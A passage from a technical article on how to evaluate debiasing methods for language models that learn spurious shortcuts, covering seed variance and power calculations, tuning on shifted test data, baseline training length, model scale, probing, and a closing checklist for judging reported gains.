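| An unbroken run of words | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| A complete clause or phrase | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

On pairs that swap subject and object, one run scored 0% and another 66%. A researcher who ran standard fine-tuning once and a useless debiasing method once could therefore report a very large gain. Each row covers 5,000 sentence pairs, so random selection of pairs would give the first row a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, which is too small to explain the spread between runs.

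*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that runs that did well on rearranged sentences and those that did badly lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A debiasing method might therefore work by sending more runs into the better basin. An average score would not show this, so researchers should publish the score of every run.

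Choosing the seed with the best validation score may not help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. For BERT-base, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The standard deviation of test error across seeds was 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that it would have been 0.21 with unlimited test data. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points and the estimate was 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

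### How many seeds a two-point gain needs

Suppose a method truly raises the average score by δ points, and the scores of both the method and the baseline vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

runs of each. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

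Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, measured a standard deviation of 3.4 points for BERT-base on the whole of HANS. For a two-point gain, the formula gives

n = 2 × 7.84 × 3.4²/2² ≈ 45.3,

or 46 runs of each method. The table repeats the calculation for other standard deviations.

| Model and test | Standard deviation | Runs of each method to detect 2 points |
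|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, all of HANS | 0.9 | 4 |
| BERT-large, MRPC | 2.24 | 20 |
| BERT-base, all of HANS | 3.4 | 46 |
| BERT-base, rearranged sentences in HANS | 12 | 565 |

The formula treats σ as known, so the smallest answer needs one or two more runs.

Most papers on debiasing use one to five seeds. With five runs of each method and a standard deviation of 3.4 points, a real two-point gain would reach significance about one time in eight. The better method would have the lower average about one time in six, and with a single run of each, it would score lower about one time in three. Reporting only the best of five runs would add about four points to a method's score even if the method had no effect.

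Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of r, the number is multiplied by 1 − r, so 46 runs become 23 when r is 0.5. Even with paired runs, Yu and colleagues could not distinguish Causal Fine-Tuning from simple weight averaging using five seeds.

The standard deviation also needs checking. Tu and colleagues give BERT's HANS accuracy as 62.5% in two tables, with a standard deviation of 3.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. Training on several related datasets at once raised the score to 68.2%, a difference they report as significant at p < 0.001. The p-value is that low if the standard deviation is 0.2, but it is about 0.01 if the standard deviation is 3.4. The larger figure is more plausible, because the three parts of HANS had standard deviations of 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2.

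### Settings chosen with the shifted test in view

Uneven tuning can produce an apparent gain even with many seeds. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with eight methods intended to work on new domains, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), group DRO and an MMD penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven image datasets and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, data splits and seeds, so their error bars include chance variation from the search for settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

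No method beat standard training's average by more than one point, whichever rule the researchers used to choose settings. Their standard training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect that a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning explain most of this lead, and note that rival methods might also benefit from them.

The coloured digits, where colour correlates with the label, show how much the selection rule can matter. The table gives average accuracy on them.

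| Data used to choose settings | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads by 11.7 points only if the researcher tunes on the shifted data. So IRM can learn a more robust predictor, but tuning on the usual validation data does not find the settings that produce it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. They also ask researchers to label any result that relied on the test domain.

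Their overall finding is stronger evidence about new domains than about confounding. In the other six datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. A method that doesn't improve on standard training on those datasets could still help when P(Y|Z) changes.

Tuning on the shifted test can inflate a score even if the settings make no difference. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the best of 20 runs will average about six points above the mean. A new method that gets 20 runs will therefore look better than a baseline that gets one. This may account for part of the improvement Sun and Troitskii report, since they chose compression levels on their test data.

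Text studies since 2020 support the emphasis on tuned baselines, but not the idea that nothing beats standard fine-tuning. Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing matched group DRO on CivilComments but fell well behind it on MNLI. Waldis and colleagues found that validation loss and F1 were less closely related during fine-tuning when models were tested on new topics, domains and languages than on in-distribution data. For example, if a model's probability for the correct label drops from 95% to 90%, its loss roughly doubles but its prediction stays the same. A researcher who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore discard a better classifier.

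### A baseline trained for long enough

Debiasing papers often train the baseline for three or four passes over the data, which is enough for accuracy on the ordinary test set to level off. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for up to 20 passes. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

With longer fine-tuning, Tu and colleagues' BERT-base model reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the original HANS paper. Some of that difference may be luck, because the 100 three-pass runs averaged about 57%. Even so, longer training seems to add several points, about as much as many bias-only methods do. In the *UNMASK* comparison, for instance, BERT trained with a product of experts scored only 1.3 points higher than Tu and colleagues' standard fine-tuned model. The experiments differ in other ways, so this does not show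 that the product of experts is useless, but a fair comparison would train the baseline for longer.

Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. Of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 are non-entailments in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The HANS paper reports only 261, presumably because it used a stricter rule. The loss on high-overlap non-entailments took more than 15 passes through the training data to approach zero, much longer than the average loss did.

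Researchers tested this explanation by removing the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap from the training set. With 6.4% of the data removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, as models without pretraining did. Removing the same number of random examples had little effect. Pretraining thus helped models generalise from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some.

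Models need more counterexamples to overcome some shortcuts than others. The Quora paraphrase data contain only 247 PAWS-like counterexamples, and BERT-base scored 36.1% on the Quora part of PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

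Training on related datasets at the same time raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs. Most of this gain also depended on the counterexamples. Removing the PAWS-like pairs from the Quora training data reduced the score to 38.2%, while removing the same number of random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%. A practitioner can therefore compare a debiasing method with the simpler options of adding related data or collecting a few hundred more counterexamples.

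### Whether larger models still take shortcuts

Tu and colleagues found that larger models and more pretraining helped on HANS but much less on PAWS. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

| Model | HANS | PAWS, Quora part |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

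In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested a shortcut based on grammar. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion weights on 21,606 prompts about facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in or what genre a work belongs to. The prompts for each kind of fact had their own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on prompts that expressed one kind of fact in the sequence used for another.

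| Test prompt (instruction-tuned models) | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording, usual pattern | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Antonyms of key words, usual pattern | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Training wording from another kind of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Paraphrase of the usual prompt | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase of another kind's prompt | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

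The models kept giving the expected answer when antonyms changed the meaning of the prompt, but often failed when the prompt used the grammatical pattern of another kind of fact. Larger models handled paraphrases of the usual prompt better, but the largest lost the most accuracy when the pattern changed. Models without instruction tuning behaved similarly. Each kind of fact had only one pattern in training, so the data contained no counterexamples. The result fits Tu and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained models also fail without them.

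Shaib and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, but this evidence is weaker. For each input, they labelled a prompt template "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it did not. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with the reworded in-domain templates and 0.36 with the reworded cross-domain ones. They call the result speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these data. Sorting templates by success also makes some gap likely, since a template that fails in its original wording will often fail with a synonym too. The test therefore cannot distinguish a grammatical shortcut from templates that are harder to follow. They did not test reasoning models.

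A larger model was not reliably better in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) either. The study compared supervised fine-tuning with two ways of training on preferences, DPO and KTO, at spurious-correlation levels of 10% and 90%. These are the accuracies on one instruction-following task at 90%:

| Training method | Llama, 3 billion weights | 8 billion | 70 billion |
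|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.314 |
| DPO | 0.358 | 0.372 | 0.382 |
| KTO | 0.450 | 0.330 | 0.416 |

Of the three sizes, the largest model ranked first with DPO, second with KTO and last with supervised fine-tuning. With DPO, average accuracy across the three sizes was 0.401 at the 10% level and 0.371 at the 90% level. Differences of a few points on one task could easily be due to the seed, so these figures are not good evidence that scale helps or harms.

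In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on invented biographies in which surnames predicted attributes such as birthplace. Strengthening the correlation made the models worse at recalling facts about people in the training data and less likely to say they didn't know the answer when asked about anyone else. Larger models were no less affected. With GPT-5 and three open-weight models, they tested whether existing methods could detect wrong answers, not whether fine-tuning could remove a shortcut.

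Nobody appears to have tested confounder-based fine-tuning on a current frontier model. Much of the HANS evidence comes from BERT-base, which has 110 million weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used GRASP on a model with 32 billion weights, and Ding and colleagues applied back-door adjustment to the output of a frozen model with 70 billion. A gain on BERT may not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger, which may already have learned from the same counterexamples without debiasing.

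### Other shortcuts and natural shifts

Learning to avoid one shortcut may not help a model avoid a closely related one. When Tu and colleagues added related datasets, BERT's accuracy on the rearranged sentences in HANS rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, counting both entailed and non-entailed pairs. On unbroken runs of words, it rose only from 52.7% to 53.1%. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI involve rearranged words, so accuracy improved mainly where the training data already had counterexamples. Utama and colleagues' mixed results on other inference datasets showed that bias-only training can replace one weakness with another.

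Broader benchmarks can test whether a gain holds across more tasks and datasets. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues released in 2023. BOSS covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition and question answering. Each task has one dataset for training and in-distribution testing, and three from other sources for out-of-distribution testing. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) describes GLUE-X, which has eight datasets for training and 16 for evaluation.

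A better score on such a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses the confounder less. According to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), models with better in-distribution performance also tended to be more robust in evaluations on BOSS. A debiased model should therefore be compared with a standard one of similar in-distribution accuracy. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because the confounder may have the same relation to the label in the new data.

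An average over many shifts can hide opposite effects. Yuan and colleagues found that in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, did better overall than fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data. Waldis and colleagues found that in-context learning did better in new domains with very different label proportions, but fine-tuning did better on new topics. Back-door adjustment on clinical notes helped with only one direction of shift, so a fair test should include shifts in both directions.

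### Bias that remains in the representation

Researchers sometimes check a debiased model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the spurious variable from the model's internal vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, report that debiasing can make the bias easier to extract. This is compatible with debiased models' better scores on challenge sets, because a probe measures what information the vectors contain, while a challenge set measures how the model uses it.

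In the two-website example, suppose a model represents each review with two numbers, w for the wording and t for the source tag, each either +1 or −1. Its last layer computes the log-odds of a positive label as

1.39w + 0t.

A probe can recover the tag perfectly from t, yet changing the tag never changes the prediction. Some debiasing methods may even encourage a model to keep such information. Learned-mixin, for instance, must use the main model's last layer to determine when the shortcut applies.

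Editing the tag and counting the changed predictions is therefore a more direct test. The probe result still matters if someone plans to train the model further, because retraining the last layer on the original reviews with the usual loss would raise the weight on t from 0 towards 2.20, and the model would follow the tag again. A failed probe is not conclusive either, since the information may be present in a form that a small classifier cannot read.

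### A checklist for a reported gain

1. Calculate the number of seeds from the variation between runs on the shifted test, and publish every run's score.
2. Give the baseline and the new method equal tuning, and choose settings without the shifted test data.
3. Train the baseline until its accuracy on held-out counterexamples stops rising.
4. Compare the method with balanced data, weight averaging and a larger supply of counterexamples.
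5. Test shifts in both directions, and report results for each group or type of example separately.
6. Try at least one other shortcut and one natural shift, using a baseline with similar in-distribution accuracy.
7. Edit the spurious feature and count the changed predictions, even if a probe finds no trace of it.
8. Repeat the comparison on the model that will be deployed, or one of similar size.
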